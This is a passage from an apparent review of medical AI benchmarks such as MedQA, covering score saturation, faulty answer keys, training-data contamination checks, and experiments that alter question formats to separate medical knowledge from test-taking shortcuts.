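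The matching was also rough, since a drug can appear in a doctor's plan for a reason unrelated to the exam question. The models also had answer options on MedQA but none on the notes, so part of the drop comes from the format. All seven models are now old, but newer systems still show a gap. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score around 92 on medical exams and at most 44.8% on BRIDGE, a test built from real clinical text. But BRIDGE has different tasks, which may just be harder.

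Alaa's team assessed content validity by sorting the questions and notes into 15 clinical scenarios, and found that MedQA had disproportionately many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. OpenEvidence's query log supports this finding. The notes also contained many more medical concepts than the vignettes, and much of that detail was irrelevant to the decision. The team proposes that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validation scores, so that no patient data has to leave the hospital.

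Deborah Raji, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of that paper, has also argued that the field should pay much less attention to exams. She and other colleagues made the case in NEJM AI in February 2025, and Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* summarizes it. In their view, exam benchmarks don't capture the nuanced decisions real cases require, can't evaluate different types of clinical task, and leave out what nurses and other staff know. Science News also reports that only 5% of studies in a review of health care language models used real patient data. Raji recommends collecting the queries that pilot users type, asking people to try to make the model fail, and getting usage data from hospitals.

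This argument applies best to work that MedQA does not test, such as summarizing records or writing prescriptions. It applies less well to a doctor looking up a fact about a drug. Raji also told Science News that multiple-choice questions are "not indicative" of real doctors' performance, which is a stronger claim than the Pennsylvania data support.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, blame unstated assumptions about how people will use a model. In the patient study they use as an example, the model was right 95% of the time when it worked alone on cases written by doctors, but only 34% of patients who consulted it could name their condition afterward. Raman and colleagues attribute 12 points of this 61-point gap to how patients word their questions, 19 to back-and-forth conversation, and 30 to how patients interpret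 the answer. A more realistic benchmark could reproduce the first two, but measuring the third requires watching people. The third part is presumably smaller for doctors, who are better at judging medical advice.

### Turning a query into an exam question

The doctor of the woman with low potassium typed "k 2.9 on chlorthalidone stop or just replace, ok to switch to losartan". An exam writer who wanted to test the same knowledge might produce this:

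> A 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure has had muscle cramps for two weeks. She started chlorthalidone a month ago and takes no other drugs. Her blood pressure is 134/82 mm Hg and her serum potassium is 2.9 mEq/L. Her magnesium, kidney function and electrocardiogram are normal. What is the most appropriate next step? (A) Continue chlorthalidone and recheck potassium in three months (B) Replace chlorthalidone with furosemide (C) Give oral potassium and replace chlorthalidone with losartan (D) Replace chlorthalidone with hydrochlorothiazide. Key: C

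The exam question keeps the pharmacology of the doctor's query. Furosemide and hydrochlorothiazide also lower potassium, so a model that chose B or D would probably have given the doctor bad advice too. But the exam writer has already done much of the clinical reasoning by recognizing that magnesium matters, because low magnesium makes low potassium hard to correct, and that kidney disease would make it risky to combine losartan with potassium. A model answering the query has to identify these points itself.

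A good reply to the doctor might begin by asking about the patient's kidney function and whether she takes digoxin. The exam question doesn't offer asking for more information as an option, so a model that never asks for missing facts loses no points.

The writer also had to leave out some reasonable treatments. Some doctors would keep the chlorthalidone at a lower dose and add spironolactone, which helps the body retain potassium. This treatment can't be one of the distractors, because the question would then have two defensible answers.

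An exam score also does not show how uncertain a model's answer was. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to C gets the same point as one that rates C only slightly more likely than B, although the second should warn the doctor. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists communicating uncertainty and deciding on incomplete information among the clinical skills that written exams cannot assess.

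The doctor probably also wants a reply of a few lines, with a dose, a date for the next blood test and a source to check. Exam scoring counts only the chosen letter, so a model that picks the right one could get full marks even if it wrote two pages and cited a guideline that doesn't exist.

A model's medical knowledge is probably an unreliable guide to how well it asks questions, expresses uncertainty and cites sources, because these skills depend heavily on how a company tunes its product. Leaving them out of an exam could therefore distort a ranking of models, though the models with the most medical knowledge might also be the best at them.

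### Scores near the maximum

Even a well-designed closed test stops separating models once they all answer nearly everything correctly, a state known as saturation. Suppose a model answers 487 of 500 questions correctly, or 97.4%. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which the score would shift with a different set of 500 similar questions, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.974 × 0.026/500) ≈ 0.0071

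or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% range therefore runs from roughly 96.0% to 98.8%.

On a 500-question test, a model that scores 97.4% gets 13 questions wrong, and one that scores 96.4% gets 18 wrong. The lower score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is larger than the difference. If the models answered separate sets of questions, each would need to answer about 2,300 for a one-point gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level, nearly twice as many as the standard MedQA test set contains.

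This slightly understates the evidence for the better model, since both models normally answer the same questions. A paired comparison counts only the questions that exactly one model got right. The most favorable case for the better model is that the other missed the same 13 questions and five more. Even then, the test could not reliably tell the two apart, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, more often than the usual standard of one in 20 allows.

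For 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points in the middle of the scale and smaller near the top. But the gaps between models have shrunk even more, which makes them harder to distinguish from sampling error. In 2022, Flan-PaLM's lead over the previous record was too large for any reasonable margin of error to explain. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* describes the same narrowing among leading models on established public benchmarks.

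A narrow spread of scores also weakens the correlation between a benchmark and any other measure. If the correlation across all models is r, and the leading models have only a fraction u of the full spread in scores, the correlation among the leaders is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. Kim and Yoon (2025) measured a correlation of 0.59 between benchmark scores and clinical performance in data on 85 models. If the leaders had a fifth of the full spread, the formula would give them a correlation of about 0.14. Random error reduces it further. If half of the variation among the leaders' scores were noise, the figure would fall to about 0.10.

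A study of only the newest models could find almost no correlation even if MedQA separates strong models from weak ones quite well. A correlation that comes mostly from older, weaker models is also a poor basis for choosing between two leading ones. Studies of doctors have a similar problem because everyone in them has passed the exam. The link between knowledge and patient care might look stronger if people who failed could also practice.

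### What a low score can rule out

Qiao Jin, who led the work on PubMedQA, defends closed tests as a quick first screen. He argues on his personal blog that a model that can't reach 60% on MedQA should never go on to clinical evaluation, just as a student who fails the USMLE never treats patients. The reasoning is that a good answer requires knowledge. If a model can neither recall nor look up that chlorthalidone lowers potassium, it can't advise the doctor well, even if it asks for more details.

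OpenEvidence got a perfect score on the licensing exam. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether, if the tool had done badly, people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative or treated the result as a weakness to fix. If knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for answering clinicians' questions, it's reasonable to worry about a bad score and still not be very impressed by a good one.

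A low score needs checking before anyone uses it to reject a model, though, because it can come from a formatting problem, as Command R+'s did. In Alaa's test, Llama 3 scored 54% on MedQA, below Jin's threshold, but did better than the other six models on the real notes. It was right on only 48% of the notes, so it was hardly ready for patients, but applying the threshold would have excluded the best of the seven models. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* notes that some systems with modest benchmark scores have brought clinical benefits. It still supports using benchmarks to find promising models, but not to justify deployment.

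Closed tests are also easy to repeat, so outsiders can check a company's claim and developers can see whether an update has made a model worse. Alaa and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models, because most researchers can't install a model in a health system to see whether it helps. Sun and colleagues want to keep benchmarks, and suggest statistical methods that estimate each question's difficulty along with each model's ability.

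MedQA has become less useful as a screen because a 60% threshold would now exclude almost none of the systems a hospital is likely to consider. Jin suggests addressing MedQA's saturation by writing harder multiple-choice questions.

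## Audits of what the datasets contain

Auditing the existing multiple-choice questions is useful before writing harder ones. An auditor can judge their quality without ranking any models, by reading the questions, checking the answer keys and sorting the questions by topic. It is harder to tell whether models saw the questions during training, because companies rarely publish their training data.

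### Broken questions

For *Medmarks*, a practicing physician read samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA (a set of health care exam questions). The physician judged whether each question was clear, gave enough clinical context, and had correct and appropriate options. The appendix prints 15 faulty items but doesn't say how many the physician read, so readers can see the kinds of faults but can't work out how common they are.

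The six MedMCQA examples are mostly garbled or incomplete. One asks for the right blade angle for cleaning below the gum, but its four options are just the letters A to D. Another asks for the concentration of tropicamide, an eye drop that widens the pupil, and lists four numbers without units. A third begins "Sho structured primi gravida", and the physician couldn't tell what it was asking. The phrase is probably a garbled version of "short-statured primigravida", meaning a short woman in her first pregnancy, and a language model might well interpret it correctly.

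All three MedQA examples refer to something missing: a photograph of a woman's nails, the summary of a study, and the heart tracing (ECG) of a 63-year-old man with chest pain. The physician judged that nobody could answer the last question without the tracing. But the text describes his fast, irregular pulse and very low blood pressure, and a practiced test taker would probably guess that he needs an electric shock to restore his heart rhythm. A model can earn the point by making the same guess.

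One CareQA item is about the treatment of choice for a diabetic patient with a large infected swelling near the anus. The options include surgical drainage, and giving antibiotics and waiting to see what happens. The physician objected that the patient needs both surgery and antibiotics. None of the options combines them, though a doctor could easily give that answer in free text.

The PubMedQA examples look the worst. One reads "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?" The malformed examples look like they come from the dataset's large artificial part, in which a program turned article titles into questions by putting a word such as "do" or "is" in front. The 500 test questions come from titles that were already questions, so these faults probably don't affect scores and may be the least important.

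Answer keys can also be plainly wrong. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found an example in the MedExQA dataset. For a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, the key listed the ninth nerve, but the fifth supplies the main chewing muscles.

### How much of MedQA is faulty

The most thorough check of MedQA comes from Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024). At least three US physicians answered each question in the test set, judged the official answer, and noted any missing information. The researchers then repeatedly sampled three of each question's raters and counted a fault when all three agreed on it. The question counts in the table are calculated from the shares.

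| Fault | Share of questions | Approximate number out of 1,273 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one correct answer | 0.7% | 9 |
| Total | 7.4% | 94 |

The total depends heavily on the voting rule. The researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions when a majority of the committee was enough to reject one. The true share of bad questions is therefore partly a matter of definition, and the lower figure is safer to quote because it excludes questions on which the physicians disagreed.

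Other counts differ because they cover different parts of the dataset. *MExAS* (2026), a test of how thoroughly AI agents search, reused 531 clinical texts that another team had built from MedQA questions. It dropped 48 of them (9%) because the text referred to a missing figure. That is more than twice the share Google's physicians found, but a question that mentions a figure can still be answerable without it.

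*FindTheFlaws* (2025) selected 319 MedQA questions that were hard for a version of GPT-4, which got 80% of them wrong according to the key. One group of clinicians agreed with the key only about 54% of the time, and agreed with the model about as often. Their rate of disagreement with the key can't be taken as the error rate of MedQA as a whole, since the questions were chosen for difficulty and the clinicians must have made some mistakes. But it suggests that when a strong model disagrees with the key, the model isn't always wrong.

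Exam answer keys still compare well with some alternatives. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate values such as risk scores from patient notes, and its makers used language models to help produce the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated auditor flagged 279 of MedCalc-Bench's 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors, and physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven reviews they did at that stage. Harder multiple-choice tests also need a lot of checking. In *MedXpertQA* (2025), expert reviewers of the text questions, which have about ten options each, found and corrected 399 questions with inapplicable options and 73 with inconsistent information.

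### Full marks on a faulty key

By Google's figures, 2.9% of MedQA questions have a wrong answer key, so a clinician who always gave the best medical answer could score at most about 97%. She would score about 94% if she also had to guess on the questions with missing information and picked the official answer to half of the ambiguous ones.

Leading models now do better than that, including Darwin, the OpenEvidence model with the perfect score. If the 660 questions Darwin answered were typical of MedQA, about 19 had a wrong answer key, and a perfect score means Darwin gave the wrong answer to each of them.

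There are several possible explanations, some of them innocent. The company may have removed faulty questions before the test. Google's physicians may have been mistaken about some of the keys, as their agreement was lower on wrong keys (87.6%) than on missing information (94%). Models may also have learned how exam writers think, including simplifications that specialists would object to. The least innocent explanation is that the models had seen the answers. Whichever is right, the last few points on MedQA partly measure agreement with the people who wrote the key, so a higher score in that range is weak evidence that a model is better at medicine.

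Faulty questions explain much less of the error in older models. Google's Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the full test and 91.8% once the researchers removed the faulty items. These figures imply that it missed roughly 18% of the faulty questions and 8% of the sound ones, but the faulty questions accounted for only about 17 of its 113 mistakes. It still matched the answer key on about four out of five faulty questions, which fits the idea that a model can often guess what was in the missing picture.

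### Clinical settings the datasets cover

A dataset with a perfect key could still contain the wrong sort of question. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond MedQA*, surveyed medical datasets and sorted them in two ways. The first is by clinical background, meaning what the model learns about the patient:

- no background, as in "What are the symptoms of diabetes?"
- precise information, where a short case supplies the relevant facts and little else
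- rich information, where the facts are buried in long records, test results or images
- incomplete information, where the model has to ask for what it needs

The second is by type of question: true or false, multiple choice, short answer, or open-ended. A program can check a short answer, such as a disease code or a drug dose, against a key even though the model is given no options.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that most medical question-answering datasets still pair precise information with multiple-choice questions, while open-ended questions and rich or incomplete information are common in practice. The invented MedQA item about the woman with muscle cramps follows the dataset pattern. Her doctor's typed query is open-ended and gives incomplete information. A typical request to the record assistant at Duke is also open-ended but comes with rich background information.

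The survey gives no percentages for this, and a dataset's category isn't fixed. Some researchers have turned MedQA cases into conversations in which the model must question a simulated patient, which moves them from precise to incomplete information. The narrow coverage therefore comes partly from how people use the questions.

Bedi and colleagues reviewed evaluations rather than datasets in a systematic review published in JAMA in January 2025. It is probably the source of the Science News figure that only 5% of studies of health care language models used real patient data. Because the figure is a share of studies, 50 teams testing their models on MedQA would add 50 studies without real patient data but only one dataset. The figure therefore shows which data researchers tend to use. Better datasets may exist that few people use, perhaps because patient records are hard to share.

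### Records and test results in consumer benchmarks

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), all Apple employees, made a more detailed count in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, but of consumers' questions. They collected 20,034 queries from six public benchmarks, none of which is a licensing exam. Two of the benchmarks consist of short search-style questions, one of posts to a medical forum, one of simulated conversations with a chatbot, and two of data from fitness trackers. The researchers then excluded 1,327 queries that seemed to come from health professionals, the ones most relevant to clinicians.

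OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled most of the remaining 18,707 queries on 16 points, including the patient's age group, the purpose of the question, and any test results it contained. As a check, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 label 4,967 of the same queries, and the two models agreed on 90% of labels. Two physicians also reviewed 80 queries and found 97% of the labels reasonable. This makes gross errors unlikely, although physicians may find a label reasonable even if they would have chosen a different one.

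Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the queries, imaging reports in 3.8%, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5%, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. (People don't necessarily ask a chatbot about the same things they see a doctor for, so the second number is only a rough yardstick.)

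The fitness-tracker data lower these shares. They consist of 3,271 prompts made by splitting up 857 case studies. These prompts are more than a sixth of the total, and all are labeled as wearable data. Without them, laboratory results would appear in about 6.4% of queries and copied records in about 0.7%. The share with copied records is still very low, which matters because patients increasingly bring such documents to chatbots.

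This is indirect evidence about clinicians' questions, but it shows that a benchmark can have free-text questions and still leave out most of the material that a hospital's record assistant works with, so removing the answer options doesn't by itself make a test resemble clinical work.

### Looking for test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It's a reasonable worry with MedQA because its questions came from public websites, and many other sites have since copied them.

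The most direct way to test whether a model has already seen the test questions is to search its training data. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) checked for runs of eight words shared between its training examples and the test questions, and found an overlap of 0.12% for MedQA and 0.24% for PubMedQA. But the search covered only the examples used for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, and models are trained on far more text before that. A search for identical wording also misses paraphrases and translations.

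The developers then tested the model on 100 new questions written by physicians. It scored 73.0% on these and averaged 75.1% on the benchmarks, which the developers took as ruling out inflation from memorized questions. But with only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 82%, so the result is compatible with ten points of inflation. The new questions may also have been easier than the benchmark questions.

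Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they prompt the model instead. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, researchers asked GPT-4 to reproduce official USMLE questions and measured how close its text came to the originals. They found no sign of memorization but cautioned that the lack of a match does not prove the questions were absent from the training data.

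*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models trained on medical benchmark questions reproduced only 14% to 21% of the answer options that had been removed from those questions. An auditor who used this test without knowing about the training could easily have concluded that most of the questions were new to the models. A model may also remember which answer goes with a case without being able to recite either.

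Another way to test for contamination is a quiz in which the model has to pick the original wording of a question from several paraphrases. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used this quiz on its exam questions and found negligible contamination. The paper points out that the standard quiz prompt names the dataset, and its own dataset has no well-known name to help a model recall the questions, so the test may be less sensitive than usual.

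*PersianMedQA* (2025) searched the web for fewer than 50 of its questions and compared models' accuracy across exams from 2011 to 2024. If models had memorized older exams, their accuracy should drop on newer ones. It did drop in 2020 and 2021, but the paper attributed this to harder exams during the pandemic. In any comparison across years, a change in difficulty can imitate or hide contamination. A controlled audit of medical image questions, *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026), also found no evidence of contamination, but covered only four main models and three main benchmarks.

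### Rebuilding a question from its options

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) has the best recent evidence on the standard closed tests. The researchers showed 12 models only the answer options from 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (a set of USMLE practice cases) and asked them to write each question. An LLM judge decided whether the model's question matched the hidden original. The best model succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and the weakest on 9.3%.

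Some of these successes must come from inference. The options "lisinopril, spironolactone, chlorthalidone, losartan" suggest a question about blood pressure drugs, perhaps one about potassium. A model with more medical knowledge would be better at this kind of guessing, which may be why success at rebuilding questions correlated at 0.87 with accuracy on the closed tests. The judge seems reliable, since it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrased questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches.

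Every model was more accurate on the questions it could rebuild, by 7.4 points on average. Even if memorization explained that whole gap, it would add only about two points to a top model's total score, because a top model can rebuild about a quarter of the questions. The effect could be larger if the models had also memorized questions they failed to rebuild, or smaller if the questions they could rebuild were simply easier.

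Another result counts against memorization as the main explanation for the ranking. Nananukul and Kejriwal paired a larger and a smaller model from each of six companies and looked at the questions that only the larger one got right. The larger models could reconstruct these questions 6.5 points less often, on average, than questions in general, so their advantage came mostly from less familiar questions.

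The answers to MedMCQA's official test set are private, so a developer has to submit predictions to get a score. This precaution doesn't cover the validation questions, whose answers are public. Nananukul and Kejriwal used validation questions, reusing a sample from an earlier team.

Contamination tests also do not cover preparation that is allowed. MedQA comes with 10,178 training questions in the same style as the test, and *Medmarks* packages them so that developers can train models on them. This training tunes a model for the exam without leaking any test questions.

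### Effects on the ranking of models

The number of faulty questions limits how much they can distort a ranking. By the stricter count, about 94 of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set are faulty. If one model leads another by more than 94 questions, or 7.4 points, it would still be ahead with the faulty ones removed, even if it had answered all of them correctly and the other model had missed them all. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, the best models scored 94.7% on MedQA and the weakest 67.5%, a gap too large for faulty questions to explain. Faulty questions could easily explain a lead of two or five questions, like Darwin's over its nearest competitors.

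Gaps in coverage have no such limit. An audit can show that a benchmark has few laboratory reports or no incomplete cases, which a hospital should know if it needs a model for those tasks. But an audit, like a count of clinicians' queries, can't show whether the gap affects how models rank. Rajkomar and colleagues state that they did not test whether models do worse in the neglected areas. Researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of question to find out whether the ranking changes.

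## Experiments that change the format of exam questions

Researchers can change the format of exam questions while keeping their medical content, then compare the same model's accuracy on both versions. The difference is the part of the score that depended on the format. If a model scores 90% with answer options and 70% without them, 20 points came from the options.

This reasoning holds only if the reformatted question still has a correct answer and is otherwise as hard as the original. Most objections to these experiments concern one of those two conditions. Because the questions are still exam questions, the experiments test only one of the differences between an exam and a clinician's query.

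The invented MedQA item about the woman with muscle cramps can illustrate the main alterations researchers make. It asks which drug most likely caused her low potassium and offers lisinopril, spironolactone, chlorthalidone (the correct answer) and losartan. A researcher could delete the options and let the model write an answer, or delete the case and leave only the options. They could also replace "chlorthalidone" with "none of the other answers", shuffle or relabel the options, or have a simulated patient reveal the facts in conversation.

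### What guessing adds to a score

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)g

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%, on average. If it can always eliminate two wrong options before guessing, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

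If all models are equally good at guessing, it narrows the gaps between their scores but doesn't change their ranking. On four-option questions, models that know 60% and 70% of the answers and guess blindly on the rest would average 70% and 77.5%. The ranking can change when one model is better at eliminating options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and can always eliminate two wrong options on the rest would average 80%, more than the model that knows 70% and guesses blindly.

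Guessing adds (1 − k)g to a model's score, where k is the share of answers it knows and g is its chance of guessing the rest correctly. This amount shrinks as models improve. A model that knows 95% of the answers gains only 2.5 points from guessing, even if it can always eliminate two of the four options.

Some exams deduct points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. With four options and a penalty of a third of a point, blind guessing gains nothing on average, but guessing after ruling out two options still gains points. *When AI models take the exam* compared five models with 442 medical students on exams with negative marking from four courses at a Spanish university. The models answered every question and still beat the median student in all four courses.

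### Taking the options away

*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreeMedQA, which pairs multiple-choice questions from MedQA with free-response versions. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B were on average 39.43 points less accurate on the free-response versions.

This is one of the few format experiments that also tested people. They lost 22.29 points on the free-response version, so more than half of the models' drop may come from the questions being harder for everyone. The other 17 points are specific to the models.

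Guessing alone can't explain a 39-point drop, because with four options it adds at most 25 points, and only for a model that knows nothing. The options must also have helped the models recognize or work out answers they couldn't produce unaided, or the free-text grading must have been strict.

*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports a smaller gap between accuracy with and without answer options. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 191 practice questions for the UK licensing exam in two rounds. In the first round it got 88.0% right with options and 68.1% without, and in the second 93.7% and 81.7%. The gap therefore fell over time from 20 percentage points to 12, and from 26 to 15 for questions that took several steps of reasoning.

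In the first round, GPT-4 missed 61 questions without options and 23 with them, a net reduction of 62%. In the second round, it missed 35 without options and 12 with them, a net reduction of 66%. GPT-4 lacked the answer less often in the second round, but when it did, the options helped about as much as before.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in seven formats on 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU. For the free-text format, GPT-4.1 rewrote the last sentence of each question so that it made sense without options. The researchers dropped questions that depended on the options, such as those that required comparing them.

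One language model then matched each free-text answer to one of the original options. If none fit, a second model assessed whether the answer was correct anyway. The table shows the MedQA results for ten of the models. The last column shows results after the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options".

| Model | With options | Free text | Correct option replaced |
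|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 94.4% | 90.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.8% | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 88.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.8% | 83.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 83.1% | 41.7% |
| MedGemma 4B | 65.7% | 73.0% | 4.7% |
| Med42 8B | 62.9% | 74.4% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4% | 72.2% | 24.1% |
| MediPhi 3.8B | 57.1% | 72.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.5% | 67.5% | 11.1% |

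Without options, the five larger models lost 0 to 4.3 points, while the five small ones gained 7 to 15, which shouldn't happen if options only ever help. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that distractors mislead small models. Lenient grading might also contribute, because the matching model was given the options and might have matched a vague answer to the correct one. In a manual check of 300 matches, people agreed with 95.5%. Leniency could explain a few points, but it could explain 15 only if the errors were concentrated in the small models' answers.

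Differences in grading probably also help explain why Llama 3 70B and two other models lost 39 points on average in FreeMedQA, while the later Llama 3.3 70B lost nothing in ReMedQA. Suppose a model answers the invented item with "a thiazide diuretic", a drug class closely related to chlorthalidone. A strict grader would mark the answer wrong because it doesn't name the drug. The ReMedQA procedure would probably match it to chlorthalidone, the only option of that kind. Both decisions are defensible, so the size of the gap depends heavily on who or what grades the answers.

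Removing the options hardly changed the ranking. The five larger models are in the same order in the first two columns of the table, and the rank correlation across all ten models is 0.98. On MedMCQA, the five larger models also keep their order, and the correlation is 0.94. The wide range of models makes a high correlation more likely, and the gaps between the top three on MedQA are small enough to be due to chance. Still, this is good evidence that a closed test can rank models by how often they would reach the correct answer without seeing the options, at least on exam questions.

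The free-text answers only had to contain the correct drug, diagnosis or fact. ReMedQA did not test the quality of whole answers, on which Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM differed.

### Answering without the question

Some researchers remove the question and keep the options. When Singh and colleagues hid the whole question, GPT-4o still chose the correct option 37.34% of the time, and the three models tested averaged 6.7 points above chance. In ReMedQA, GPT-5 mini got 44.1% of MedQA questions right from the options alone, GPT-OSS 120B 39.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.8%. On the MMLU subjects, these three models got about half right.

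Some of this success probably comes from inference rather than memory, as when models rebuild questions from their options. In the invented item, lisinopril, spironolactone and losartan tend to raise potassium, whereas chlorthalidone lowers it. A test-taker who knows this pharmacology might choose chlorthalidone as the odd one out without reading about the patient.

A score of 44% without the question has only a small effect on the full score. If GPT-5 mini guesses right on 44.1% of the questions it can't otherwise answer, its MedQA score of 94.4% implies that it can answer 90.0% without guessing, close to its measured free-text accuracy of 90.1%. The same calculation gives 86.6% for GPT-OSS 120B and 86.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, two to three points below their free-text scores. Clues in the options therefore seem to add about four points to GPT-5 mini's score. They may add less, because its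 guesses are probably less accurate on the questions that are hard for it.

#### An invented organ

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tried to remove medical knowledge from the test. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and briefly described its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote multiple-choice questions from it, for a total of 488 in English. The models then translated the questions into French.

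The researchers gave the questions, but not the textbooks, to 14 models. The models averaged 63.8%, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. Two physicians, who also hadn't seen the textbooks, each answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27%.

To find out how this was possible, Griot and colleagues studied another model, DeepSeek-V3. It scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the options. Its written reasoning contained explicit exam tactics, such as the claim that highly specific answers are "often correct when other choices are generic". It also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to invented ones, which sometimes gave the right answer. It got one question wrong by treating a scan named after the Glianorex as necessarily the best test for a Glianorex disease.

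One objection is that the language models that wrote the questions may have phrased correct answers in ways that other language models recognize and physicians don't. To guard against this, Griot and colleagues used two different models as writers and shuffled the options. They also found no sign that DeepSeek-V3 chose answers by length. But people wrote the MedQA questions, so a model's score on the Glianorex probably overstates how well the same tactics would work on MedQA.

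The human comparison is also weak evidence. The two physicians said that the unfamiliar terms forced them to guess, and people who looked for clues in the wording might have done better.

Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex, with a correlation of about 0.77. Test-taking skill may therefore contribute to the MedQA ranking, though a generally more capable model would presumably do better on both anyway. Most differences between models on the Glianorex were small, so test-taking skill is unlikely to explain the large gaps on MedQA.

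Meerkat, a medical model made by further training the general model Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions alone, did better than Mistral 7B on the English Glianorex questions. Real medical knowledge helps little with questions about an invented organ, so the extra training may have improved Meerkat's exam technique. The gain didn't carry over to French, so it may be specific to the language of the training questions. A hospital that ranks a model trained this way against a general one could overestimate its medical knowledge.

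#### Clues in the wrong options

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in June 2026) examined where such clues come from. Most of its stress tests concern medical images, but some also reveal answer shortcuts. One used 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Without it, GPT-5 got 37.7% of these five-option questions right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

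The researchers then replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The original wrong options must therefore have helped it guess. Exam writers choose wrong options that a test-taker could confuse with the correct answer, so a test-taker can infer something about the question's topic from the options together.

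With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9% because the wrong options became easy to rule out. A clinician's question usually comes without wrong options that could help or mislead the model.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer. A doctor would probably prefer a refusal to a guess about a scan the model hadn't seen, but on a closed test only the guess can earn a point.

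### Removing the correct answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions.

| Model | Original | Altered | Fewer correct answers |
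|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 26 |

(The article's text assigns the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently. The figures here come from its table, where the counts add up.)

In the altered version of the invented item, the options are lisinopril, spironolactone, "none of the other answers" and losartan. A model that knows how these drugs affect potassium can rule out all three. Bedi and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the problem.

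DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that lost least, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from about 3 to 19 points. This result is consistent with a weakness of older models that developers were already reducing, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. In ReMedQA, GPT-5 mini lost 22 points on MedQA after a similar replacement, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a reasoning model, lost 33. Cocchieri and colleagues limited how much these models could reason to save money, so the models might do better in normal use.

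The 32 questions that Bedi and colleagues excluded suggest a problem with the method. Many exam questions ask for the best of several treatments, so removing the best one may make the second best a reasonable answer. Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the answers automatically. If a third of their altered MedQA questions were also flawed, a clinician who always gave the best answer would score about 68%, less than GPT-5 mini's 72.4%, and the flawed questions could explain the whole drop.

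However, Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies and scored about the same on the checked questions (42.6%) as on the unchecked ones (41.7%). If many of the unchecked questions were flawed, it should have scored lower on them. The comparison is rough because only 68 questions were checked, but it suggests that flawed questions explain only part of the drop.
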